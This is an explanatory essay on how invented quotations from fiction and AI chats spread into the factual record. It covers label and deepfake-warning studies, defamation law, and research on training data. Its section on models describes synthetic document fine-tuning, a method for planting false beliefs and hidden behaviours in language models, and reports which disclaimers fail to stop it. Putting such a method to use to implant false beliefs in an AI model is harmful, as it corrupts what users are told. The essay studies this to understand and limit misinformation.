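The available figures don't measure how likely an invented line is to spread. Brewton surveyed her 65 websites because they carried the error, so they show only where it spread. Her post is about one line Thompson wrote for *Pollyanna*, a film of more than two hours with plenty of other invented dialogue that never ended up on a locket. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that false content made with AI accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That share depends on which claims its staff choose to examine, so it would rise if they took more interest in AI, even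 if nothing changed online. It also covers every kind of AI fakery, of which imagined speeches are only a part.

The evidence about which traits lead invented lines to be quoted as real has the same weakness. Short, agreeable maxims may be common among these lines partly because screenwriters write so many of them. Peter's two comments are better evidence because only one of them came to be quoted as real, but they are a single pair.

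Counting known cases also misses undetected leaks. The editors of the Oxford dictionary kept finding a complaint about constant reorganization attributed to the Roman satirist Petronius. They could rule him out because so little of his work survives, but for years they could only list the author as anonymous. The words eventually turned up in a 1957 magazine piece by Charlton Ogburn Jr. about the war in Burma, and the editors still don't know how Petronius got the credit. Ogburn's text could be found because it was in print, but if the words had come from a private chat with a model, there might have been no source to find.

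The known cases could make the risk look too high, because they leave out harmless fiction, or too low, because they leave out leaks with no traceable source. AI companies are better placed to find out than literary scholars have ever been. A developer that keeps records of conversations could take a random sample of the fiction its model wrote about real people, subject to users' privacy, and search the web a year later for distinctive sentences from it. The search would miss translations, paraphrases and anything people shared privately, but the sample would include harmless fiction as well as any that leaked.

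The answer matters because models write so much. Suppose, for illustration, that they invent 100 million lines for real people in a year. If one in ten million enters the factual record, that adds ten false quotations, which people like O'Toole could probably deal with. At one in ten thousand, there would be 10,000, far too many to trace by hand. The cases from Hall to the Arendt video are consistent with either rate.

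## Do labels stop readers from believing the invention?

Most people who repeated the speech Ted Perry wrote for Chief Seattle had never seen Perry's name on it, so we can't tell from the known cases of leakage whether a label would have worked. Psychologists have tested labels more directly by giving people a film or story that contains errors, warning some of them, and later asking everyone factual questions. In these experiments, general labels have mostly failed to stop people from believing the errors, while labels that say exactly what is invented have done much better.

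### Warnings before a history film

In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues had students read short, accurate texts about history and watch clips from films on the same subjects. The nine films included *Amadeus*, *Glory* and *The Last Samurai*. Each clip lasted about five minutes and included one fact that matched the text and one error that contradicted it. In *Elizabeth*, the queen forces her chief adviser, William Cecil, to retire, but the real Cecil advised her until he died. A week later, the students answered questions about the texts.

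Before each clip, students got no warning, a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning about the error. Education Week (2009) gives the gist of the specific one as "the film presented it this way but it really happened like this". There were two experiments, with 108 students in all according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*, and they gave this pattern:

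| Warning before the clip | Answers about the fact that the film got wrong |
|---|---|
| None | Students often gave the film's version, sometimes as much as half the time |
| General | About the same as with no warning |
| Specific | Students almost always rejected the film's version |

In the published abstract, Andrew Butler, the lead researcher, and his colleagues claim only that the specific warning "substantially reduced" the errors. Butler made a stronger claim in Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, saying that the warning "completely negated" the film's influence.

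*Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that in the second experiment, students who gave wrong answers from the film were often confident in them and sometimes believed they had read them in the text. Such a student could, in good faith, cite her textbook for the film's account of Cecil's retirement.

The films also helped students remember accurate information. When a clip agreed with the text, students recalled the fact about 50% better than if they had only read about it. A teacher can keep that benefit by giving a specific warning instead of dropping the film.

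Viewers do badly when they have to find the errors themselves. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012), in a follow-up also called *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, told some students to watch for inaccuracies and others just to watch. According to Duke Today's *Historical Inaccuracies In Movies Can Hinder Learning* (2012), the 36 undergraduates caught only 35% of the errors, and those looking for errors learned as much false information as those who weren't. Even after spotting an error, students sometimes gave it as an answer later. But they produced almost no errors when the researchers told them after the exercise what the film had got wrong.

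These students had an accurate text on the same subject, but most of the errors still didn't puzzle them. Hilary Mantel trusts readers of historical fiction to consult other sources when something puzzles them, which wouldn't help with errors like these.

### Errors in short stories

Printed fiction has a similar effect. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that contained information about the real world and then tested what they had learned. Yang (2021), in *Fiction as Autobiography*, describes statements that researchers plant in such stories. A character might mention, correctly, that Moscow is the capital of Russia or, incorrectly, that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Readers later give both answers in a general knowledge quiz, and some give the false one even though they knew the right answer before reading the story.

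Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested three ways of protecting readers. Warning them that the stories contained errors made no difference. Neither did making the stories easier to read, which should have left readers more attention for checking. Having them press a key every time they noticed an error helped, though they still learned some errors. Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had themselves identified.

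Pointing to suspicious passages can even backfire. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, drew readers' attention to phrases that might be wrong and left them to judge which ones were. This didn't make readers more resistant to the errors, and sometimes made them rely on the errors more. An author who italicized doubtful passages and explained only that "some of these lines are mine" would leave readers in much the same position.

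### What the word "fiction" does

Most novels have no warning about errors, only the word "novel" on the cover. Yang reviewed 13 studies of whether people respond differently to a work when they think it is fiction. Nearly all of them kept the content the same and changed only the label. Six found no effect, and four found an effect only in some conditions. The other three found an effect, but in one of them, people just felt slightly guiltier after a documentary about the violence in Rwanda than after a feature film about it.

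In what Yang considers the most careful of these studies, 1,742 people read stories by "Martin Rombouts", described either as a columnist writing about real events in his life or as a young author making things up. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how long people took to read the stories, how absorbed they were, how much they liked them or how well they remembered them.

None of those measures tests belief, but the few studies of persuasion found a similar pattern. One used a story about a student who is thinking of dropping out of high school. Readers formed similar views on the causes of school failure whether they thought the story came from a news report or a literary magazine. In another, Appel and Maleckar (2012) presented a story as fact, fiction or fake. Readers expected factual texts to be more trustworthy, yet Yang reports that the story persuaded them about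 equally whether it was presented as fact or fiction.

A 1994 study suggests that labeling a text as fiction could make an invented quotation slightly more dangerous, because readers may remember its wording well enough to quote it. People who thought they were reading extracts from novels read more slowly and remembered the exact wording better than people who thought the same extracts were news. But Yang points out that the instructions also told people how to read, and another team found no such difference when it printed a fairy tale to look like an article in the campus newspaper.

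### Why people remember the claim and forget the label

The usual explanation for this is that people remember what they learned for longer than they remember where they learned it. While reading a novel, a reader knows it is fiction and can discount what she reads in it about the world. Months later, she may remember that Cromwell said something cutting about monks but forget that she read it in a novel. She has lost her reason to doubt the remark, so she believes it more than she did when she read it. Psychologists call this increase in belief a sleeper effect.

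Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether the effect of a story's false claims on readers' beliefs grows over time. Of 81 people, some read a story whose characters make true and false claims about the real world, and the rest read an unrelated story. Part of each group answered questions about their beliefs immediately, and the others did so two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs at once and a larger one after two weeks. Readers asked immediately were also less certain of their beliefs than usual, but those asked two weeks later were as certain as usual.

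The experiment was small, with 81 people split across two stories and two delays, or about 20 per group. The researchers also compared different people at the two times rather than following the same ones. Still, other findings fit the explanation. Appel and Richter cite the 2003 short-story experiments, in which readers could usually tell which information came from a story soon after reading it but did worse a week later. The students who credited a film's errors to their textbook also confused the source of what they had learned.

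Forgetting the source can't be the whole cause, though. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, read stories to schoolchildren and found that the older ones were better at remembering which information came from the stories. Yet the older children were also the ones who gave the stories' errors as answers.

Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, argue that people have other ways to keep fact and fiction apart, and mostly succeed. They can reason from the content, since nobody needs to remember which book a unicorn came from to know that unicorns aren't real. Memory can also link a piece of information directly to the idea of fiction, and that link can last after the title and author are forgotten. Reasoning from content won't help much with a good invented quotation, such as Marie Curie complaining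 to her sister about the trains, because a writer who knows the period will have made sure it contains nothing impossible.

### Fakes that viewers know are fake

A fake can also influence people who still know it is fake, which forgetting can't explain. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Everyone watched a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, of a person seeming to confess to a crime or to immoral behaviour. Some participants first read a warning that it was fake. When asked about the person's guilt, most participants relied on the confession, including people who had read the warning and believed it.

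This result casts doubt on whether an "AI-generated" label is enough, but participants may have been answering from inside the story. The supplement to *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that the person confessing in the first two experiments was John Carter, an invented local politician talking over a glass of wine in a bar. Participants knew nothing else about Carter, so asking them whether he was guilty may have been like asking whether Macbeth was. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out explanations to do with how they framed the task. The warning also told people that the video was fake, but not that Carter was innocent.

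An experiment with real politicians avoids part of this problem. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before.

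Some viewers saw general tips on spotting false news before the video, and these had almost no effect. Others saw a point-by-point fact-check afterwards, which made them even less likely to believe the video but didn't repair the politician's reputation. So a specific label can correct what people think happened without changing how they feel about the person, which matters more for a sitting senator than for Napoleon. The damage to the politician's reputation had mostly faded within a week, whereas belief in Appel and Richter's false claims grew over two weeks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things and the Dutch and American viewers had mostly rejected the videos from the start.

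*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) tested warnings about a deepfake witness who accuses someone else of a crime, and found that they worked no better when viewers also had reasons to distrust the witness.

### How far the results carry over to invented quotations

The film experiments used undergraduates, who may be better than most people at learning from a text but worse than historians at noticing errors. The students also couldn't look anything up. Someone who wants to quote Cromwell in an essay can at least search for the remark, though the search may lead to a dictionary that has it wrong, as the history of the Voltaire quotation shows.

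Film may also be more persuasive than print. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6% of participants falsely remembered a made-up event after reading about it. The figure was 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake from a paid service. The results for *Elizabeth* could therefore overstate the risk from a written scene. They are probably a better guide to the risk from a talking Hannah Arendt.

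The biggest difference is that Butler's students had an accurate text to compare with the film. The specific warning repeated the right answer, and the researchers tested the students on that answer a week later. Some of the warning's success may have come from this extra review rather than from any change in how the students regarded the film. Also, none of the nine errors in the university's list is a quotation, and most contradict something historians know. The closest to pure invention is in *Marie Antoinette*, where a mob falls silent when the queen appears on her balcony, a detail found in no known record. An invented letter is usually more like the silent mob than like Cecil's retirement, because there is no true version for the reader to remember instead.

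### What a label has to contain

Eyewitness research also supports using specific labels. In these experiments, people see an event, get misleading information about it, and then answer questions. Higham and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Monitoring*, found that warnings that identified the affected questions were particularly good at helping people overcome the misinformation, and sometimes even improved their memory of what they had really seen. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found the same result, and also found that warnings work better when they explain how misinformation affects memory.

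A correction works better when it gives people something to believe in place of the error. Ecker and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, studied people's tendency to keep using information after it has been retracted. A detailed warning about this tendency reduced it, and adding a plausible alternative explanation of the events reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

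A useful label would therefore name the invented detail, say that it is invented, and give the fact if there is one. This is easy for a scene about Cecil, because the note can end with "the real Cecil served Elizabeth until he died". The Curie letter has no true version to give, so the best substitute is to say what is real, as in "Curie did win a second Nobel Prize, in 1911, but she never wrote this letter, and I made up the complaint about the trains." A note reading "This is a work of imagination" is much closer to the general warning that failed, as are the notice that Character.AI puts on every chat and the disclaimer in a film's credits.

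A novel about Cromwell contains thousands of inventions, and nobody would read a note that listed them all, so a writer who uses specific labels has to choose which inventions to mention. The sensible choices are the ones a reader could most easily take for fact, such as a quotable maxim or a document with a date and a signature.

### The note at the end of a novel

Historical novelists usually put this information in an author's note, which many readers reach only after finishing the book, if they read it at all. None of these researchers tested such a note, but it may still help, because other corrections worked when they came after the false material. These included Higham's warnings and the feedback that Umanath and her colleagues gave their students. *Debriefing works* (2023) also reports that researchers successfully corrected false stories they had shown to participants in a fake news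 study.

But a label can also have less effect if it comes late. Yang describes an experiment with radio interviews about people's jobs, in which some participants thought that the speakers were only imagining the work. Their retellings were about one and a half times as long as other people's if they thought this before they read the interviews, but there was no such difference if they found out afterwards.

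Laboratory corrections also have advantages over an author's note. They usually come soon after the error and cover only a few details, and participants have to read them. A novel takes days or weeks to read, and by the time the reader reaches the note, she may not remember the remark it corrects. A model's note under a one-page letter is closer to laboratory conditions, since the user sees both within a few minutes.

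Researchers could easily design an experiment with real novels. They could give people a historical novel about Cromwell with the author's note at the front, at the back or missing, and ask them months later which remarks on a list he really made. The long delay would be essential because Butler tested his students after only a week, and he told Live Science that people might eventually forget a specific warning and keep the false information.

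## Do labels work when a model trains on the text?

A note that says exactly what was invented can keep a reader from believing it, but an invented letter may also end up in a model's training data. The model learns to predict the letter's words with or without a note above them. If the letter has Marie Curie complaining about the trains, the model could learn from the note that she never did, or it could learn that letters like this come with notes and still learn the complaint as fact.

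### Planting false facts in a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested labels in *Believe It or Not*, a broader study of how to make a model believe something false. AI safety researchers hope to use this kind of control over a model's beliefs in their experiments, and the team wanted to know whether it produces anything like real belief or only parroting.

Their main method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revised them. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on the mixture. They did this separately for 24 false facts of four kinds:

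- Egregious: gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle: Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Before the model's knowledge cutoff: the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- After the cutoff: Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.

Curie's complaint is most like the last kind. It is plausible, and little or nothing the model has already learned contradicts it.

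A model can repeat a memorized sentence without using it for anything else, so the researchers tested belief in three ways. One of the false claims they planted was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. First, they checked whether the model used this claim in related tasks by asking it to write code for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Second, they challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and having a second model argue against it for four turns. Third, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to test whether the model represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

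The plausible falsehoods passed nearly all of these tests. Telling the model that it had learned something false lowered its belief only slightly, and giving a similar model more time to reason made almost no difference. A stricter probe could distinguish most planted facts from real knowledge, but it failed on every fact from after the cutoff and on three of the five from before it. The egregious falsehoods were more fragile. A model might use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, then correctly identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

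### Disclaimers on the documents

The researchers then added labels to the training documents. The shortest was a sentence that said the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. A third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

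| Label | Belief in plausible falsehoods | Belief in egregious falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Short disclaimer above each document | Little or no change | Reduced |
| "Makebelievistan" disclaimer | Little or no change | Reduced |
| Detailed disclaimer naming the false parts | Little or no change | Reduced |
| Disclaimer inside a training chat | No change | Reduced |
| Instruction to pretend, above a document | Weakened on one demanding test | Prevented |
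| Instruction to pretend, at the start of a chat | Prevented | Prevented |

The detailed disclaimer is close to an ideal specific label because it came before the false material in every document and identified the errors. It still made little difference unless the claim was already hard to believe.

When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether a labelled document was trustworthy, it found the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. They conclude that the model either didn't use this ability during training or absorbed the claims in spite of it. They also found that the original Llama model rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed what it believed.

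This weakens the case for labelling, at least as a protection for later models. A note like "I made up the complaint about the trains" may do little for a model that trains on the page, even if it helps everyone who reads it.

### Telling the model to pretend

The exception is the test in the last row of the table, where the researchers trained the model on chats instead of documents. Each chat began with a system prompt that set out the whole false story, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true while talking to the user. The model then answered as if cakes baked at 450°F. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer showed the planted belief.

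Their explanation is that the model learned the false answers as part of a role, which left its usual way of answering unchanged. Another possibility is that the system prompt already contained the answers, so the model could copy them and had less to learn. That can't fully explain the result, because the detailed disclaimer on the documents also summarized the falsehood and had little effect.

A request for fiction resembles the instruction to pretend. This result suggests that if a teacher writes "Be Albert Einstein and take questions from my class" and a developer later trains a model on the complete conversation, the model could learn to play Einstein without treating the invented answers as things he really said. The developer would have to keep the request with the answers. If someone posts the answers alone on a web page, a later model will train on them as an ordinary document.

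The same instruction worked less well when placed above a document. It blocked the egregious falsehoods, but for the others it mainly lowered scores on a test in which the model reads a full true account and a full false one and picks the more likely. The words "a novel" on a title page are weaker still, since they only imply that the reader should pretend.

### How many documents it takes

A single story is far less text than it took to produce these beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a false fact, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At about 500 tokens per document, that is one to five million tokens on one subject. The film line misattributed to Dickens is on at least 104 websites, about a twentieth of 2,000 documents.

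For the more plausible falsehoods, a much smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well for the same amount of training. Variety had more effect on the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning than on its false answers to direct questions. A quotation that spreads by copying could therefore teach a model to answer "Curie" when someone asks who said it, even if the model draws no other conclusions about her from it. Removing duplicates from training data is useful for this reason.

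The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and models believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Leaving a fake archive number off an invented letter would therefore probably do little to protect a model that trains on it.

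Sources seem to matter more when a model reads conflicting claims in its prompt, such as in search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models with downloadable weights and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But simply repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, which is a serious weakness when a false quotation has been widely copied.

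### Can models tell fiction from fact?

Models clearly keep much fiction separate from fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured how well this ability survives fine-tuning on false documents. They asked models whether something was real or fictional, started the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word being "real" or "fictional". They used 24 well-known fictional names and 24 invented ones, and matched each with a real thing of the same type. For example, they paired Hogwarts with Eton College, and an invented novel, *Ashes of Corrindale*, with *Wolf Hall*.

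Their score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. The fine-tuned figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact:

| Names | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | 0.992 | 0.925 |
| Newly invented | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The fine-tuned models still classified Hogwarts as fictional, but they became much more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. The average probability they assigned to an invented thing being real rose from under 1% to 34%. The invented names weren't in the training documents, so this was a general change rather than something the models had learned about *Ashes of Corrindale*.

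Fine-tuning can make a model worse at separating even well-known fiction from fact. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who devised the test, call this reality drift in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3-14B on documents describing hidden behaviours they wanted it to adopt. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The damage may have been so much greater than in Sutradhar and Roger's study because both the documents and the model were different.

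These tests are weaker evidence about historical fiction than they seem. Sherlock Holmes is fictional wherever he appears, so a model can link that fact to his name. But Marie Curie was real, and a model that correctly classifies her as real may still treat the invented letter as hers. To avoid this error, it would have to learn which particular words and events are invented, rather than which people are.

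Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, came closer to testing this. They trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, including histories, Buddhist scriptures and poetry. They then gave it 92 descriptions of each of three kinds of event and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text more surprising:

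| Kind of event | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented | Emperor Taizong orders the conquest of the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real event with an invented deed added | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

Text was least predictable to the model when a real person did something invented during a real event. The types of text ranked in the same order for four English models of different sizes and for the largest of three Japanese models, but not for the two smaller Japanese ones. So even fairly small models can learn which deeds go with which people, as well as which names are real.

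But a good historical novelist invents plausible things, which are less surprising than an art of flying. The invented events that the researchers searched for, such as the Arab campaign, were also absent from the training text, so the experiment shows how a model reacts to inventions it wasn't trained on. If the text had included a novel about the campaign, training on it would have made the campaign less surprising to the model, and more copies would probably have reduced the surprise further.

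The surprise also never led to expressions of doubt. The Chinese model used phrases of uncertainty less often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. In classical texts, "this foolish minister does not know" is often a polite opening to a confident answer, and the model had learned the phrase as a matter of style. Chen and colleagues argue that models need explicit training to admit ignorance.

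### What novels do in pretraining

None of the experiments on labels or reality drift involved pretraining a model on historical novels. Slocum and his colleagues labelled documents as false rather than as fiction, and they trained a finished model on a great deal of text about one claim. A novel about Thomas Cromwell would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus that also contains biographies of him.

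The timing of the training seems to matter too. When Nutter and colleagues trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-14B and then added the resulting changes to the finished model, the finished model's estimate of the probability that Harry Potter was real rose to 25% instead of 55%. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore exaggerate how much false text confuses a model about everything else. But the estimate measures general confusion, so this result doesn't show that a model would disbelieve the particular claims in a novel.

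Novels also differ in form from the synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues found that documents planted a belief better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another, while realism mattered much less. Novels lack both features, since a remark by Cromwell may appear once, in the middle of a conversation, and another novelist will give him different remarks. A leaked quotation is closer to the synthetic documents because every copy states that he said it, and the copies agree.

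Developers have trained models on novels since the early days of modern language models. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in The Atlantic that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. To see what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, an influential Google model from 2018. They trained one on Wikipedia alone and the other on the same number of words from a mixture that was one-quarter novels.

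On passages from Wikipedia, the version of BERT trained partly on novels guessed 63% of hidden words correctly, against 65% for the other version. It did better on pronouns and on words such as "could" and "would", but worse on some proper names. On passages from novels it scored 66% against 54%, and about half of the sentences it generated included dialogue. It had learned both styles, so it may have been able to use style as a clue to the kind of text. An imagined letter gives few stylistic clues that it is fiction. Roland and So didn't test whether BERT learned anything false from the novels.

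*FictionalQA* (2025) comes closer to that question. Training on web-style documents about invented events made models better at answering questions about those events, while training on ordinary web text alone did not. The fictional documents didn't improve the models' performance on real trivia. But a model can learn what happens in a story without treating it as fact. The problem arises when a user asks what Curie thought of the trains, without mentioning a story, and the model answers from one.

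The most useful missing experiment would be to pretrain two small models on the same text, including several novels about Cromwell, but to keep the novels' title pages and author's notes for only one model. Researchers could then ask both models what the real Cromwell said to see whether the labels helped. They could also add copies of a few invented remarks to the training text to see how much repetition it takes to overcome the labels.

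### Source tags and filters

A developer can label training text even when its author didn't. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% has no labels, because models trained only on labeled text do worse when people use them without labels. The researchers wanted to improve general performance, but a developer could put the label "historical novel" in the same place.

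Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages so that the researchers could control the structure of every text. Models trained with tags did better when given a long prompt, but were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short one. Someone checking a quotation usually types a single line, so tagging could make a model worse at recognizing that the quotation comes from fiction.

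Fine-tuning results suggest that tags limit some kinds of damage better than others. Slocum and colleagues put a short, meaningless tag in front of every synthetic document as part of their standard method. The tag made the model much less likely to bring up the planted fact in unrelated answers, but the model still affirmed the fact when asked. In experiments by Nutter and colleagues, a similar tag cut the average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to well-known fictional things being real from 52% to 26%, but it also weakened the behaviour they were trying to teach. A tag on historical novels might therefore stop a model from volunteering remarks invented for Cromwell in an essay about monasteries, but the model might still confirm them to a student who asks.

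Leaving novels out of the training data would be more drastic, and the BERT results suggest that it would make models worse at dialogue, which is much of what people want from them. A Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar trade-off. A model given extra training on fiction books scored 39.7 for world knowledge, against 41.5 for one trained on books of all kinds, but it scored higher for variety and readability (64.3 against 61.2). The lower knowledge score may reflect the missing nonfiction, so it doesn't show that the novels taught the model errors.

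A filter for fiction would also miss the texts that matter most. It could easily remove *Wolf Hall*, which publishers and libraries catalogue as a novel, but not an invented Curie letter posted without the note identifying it as fiction. For people whose letters are in print, a developer could compare supposed quotations with the published editions and leave out any that don't match. This would sometimes remove a newly discovered genuine letter, and it wouldn't work for someone like Anne Hathaway, who left no letters.

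## What the law requires for the living and the dead

A fiction label can help a writer win a defamation case even if it doesn't change what readers believe, because the judge asks what a reasonable reader or viewer would take as fact and counts the fictional frame as evidence on that question. Someone must also have the right to sue, so a writer can get into serious trouble over an invented remark attributed to a sitting senator but almost none over the same remark attributed to Napoleon, though both are equally false.

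### What a living person has to prove

Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a person who sues over a novel, a film or an imagined letter generally has to establish five things:

- Identification: people would take the character to be her.
- A statement of fact: a reasonable reader or viewer would think the passage reports something that happened.
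- Falsity: the report is untrue in substance.
- Harm: it would lower her reputation.
- Fault: the writer was at least careless. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Changing a person's name doesn't necessarily prevent readers from recognizing them. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a novelist had attended a psychologist's nude therapy sessions and then written about a therapist with a different name, appearance and degree. People who knew the psychologist still recognized him, and a California court upheld damages against the novelist.

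Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and doesn't require spite. Read literally, that definition would cover every novelist who invents a remark for a real person, because the novelist knows the person never said it. In *De Havilland v. FX* (2018), the California Court of Appeal reasoned that fiction "is by definition untrue", so writing it can't by itself amount to actual malice. A public figure has to show that the writers meant viewers to take the scene as a damaging statement of fact, or knew they might and didn't care. The fictional frame therefore matters to both what a reasonable viewer would believe and what the writer expected viewers to believe.

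In the leading American case on false quotations, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a New Yorker profile, saying that the writer Janet Malcolm had invented quotations from him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that quotation marks generally lead readers to think they are getting the speaker's exact words. A made-up quotation can do harm by asserting something false, as when an official appears to admit to a crime, or by making the speaker look bad merely for having said it. The Court added that people readily believe self-condemnation, since nobody expects a person to invent faults for himself. But it also accepted that presenting a work as docudrama or historical fiction might signal to readers that they shouldn't take its quotations literally.

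The Court held that a deliberate alteration to a quotation matters only if it materially changes the meaning, rejecting Masson's argument that any change beyond grammar should count as false. A journalist could therefore condense a politician's rambling answer into a slogan and print it in quotation marks without being liable, provided the slogan meant the same thing, though a historian would still call it a false quotation. The case went back to trial, and according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness required for libel.

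### How English law differs

English law is harder on writers. According to *Based on a true story*, a guide by media lawyers at Bird & Bird, the claimant must be identifiable in a publication that lowers her in the eyes of right-thinking people and causes serious harm to her reputation. The burden is then on the writer to prove that the statement is substantially true, or to rely on another defence such as honest opinion or public interest. The lawyers doubt that the public interest defence would help a dramatist who had taken artistic licence.

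English law has no actual malice rule either, and a writer who didn't mean to refer to anyone real can still lose. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden, "Artemus Jones", enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The author said he had made the man up. A real barrister called Artemus Jones sued, and his friends testified that they took the sketch to be about him. In December 1909 the House of Lords upheld an award of £1,750. The Lords went by what readers could reasonably understand, whereas John Searle's test for fiction depends on what the author intended.

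### What the label did in five disputes

| Dispute | What signalled fiction or fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) | The words "ad parody" in small print | The preacher Jerry Falwell lost |
| *De Havilland v. FX* (2018) | The docudrama genre | The court threw out the suit |
| *Fairstein v. Netflix* (settled 2024) | A disclaimer in the credits | Five scenes were heading for trial; Netflix moved the disclaimer to the start |
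| *Harvey v. Netflix* (pending) | "This is a true story" at the start, a disclaimer at the end | The judge allowed the defamation claim to proceed |
| Richard Taylor's claim over *The Lost King* (settled 2025) | A film "based on a true story" | Damages, and a specific label at the start |

*Hustler* printed an invented interview in which Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have believed the interview, and the Supreme Court then overturned the damages he had won for emotional distress. The small-print disclaimer and the absurdity of the story both helped the magazine's defense. A satirist is therefore safer inventing a ridiculous confession for a senator than a plausible one.

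Olivia de Havilland was 100 when the series *Feud: Bette and Joan* showed her character giving an invented interview at the 1978 Academy Awards. The character also called her sister, the actress Joan Fontaine, a "bitch", whereas de Havilland had actually called her a "dragon lady". The writers told the court that a modern audience would understand "bitch" better. The appeals judges thought most viewers know that docudramas invent conversations. They also thought that, even if viewers took the scenes as fact, the portrayal was flattering on the whole and the two insults would have much the same effect on those viewers.

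De Havilland also said that FX needed her permission to use her name and likeness. The trial judge had let her suit proceed, partly because the producers had tried to make her character realistic. The appeals court pointed out that, by this reasoning, filmmakers could face one kind of claim for an accurate portrayal and another for a fanciful one. It held that the First Amendment protects both kinds of portrayal. Haynes Boone's *U.S. Supreme Court's Denial of Actress's Petition Highlights First Amendment Protection* (2019) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, so the decision stands.

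Linda Fairstein ran the Manhattan prosecutor's sex crimes unit in 1989, when prosecutors charged five Black and Latino teenagers with attacking a jogger in Central Park. A court overturned the convictions in 2002, after another man confessed. She continued to defend the police and prosecutors in public (Castel, 2021, *Fairstein v. Netflix*). Netflix's 2019 series *When They See Us* portrays her under her own name, and she sued over twelve scenes. Judge Kevin Castel dismissed her claims over seven and let five go forward, according to extracts from his later opinion posted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

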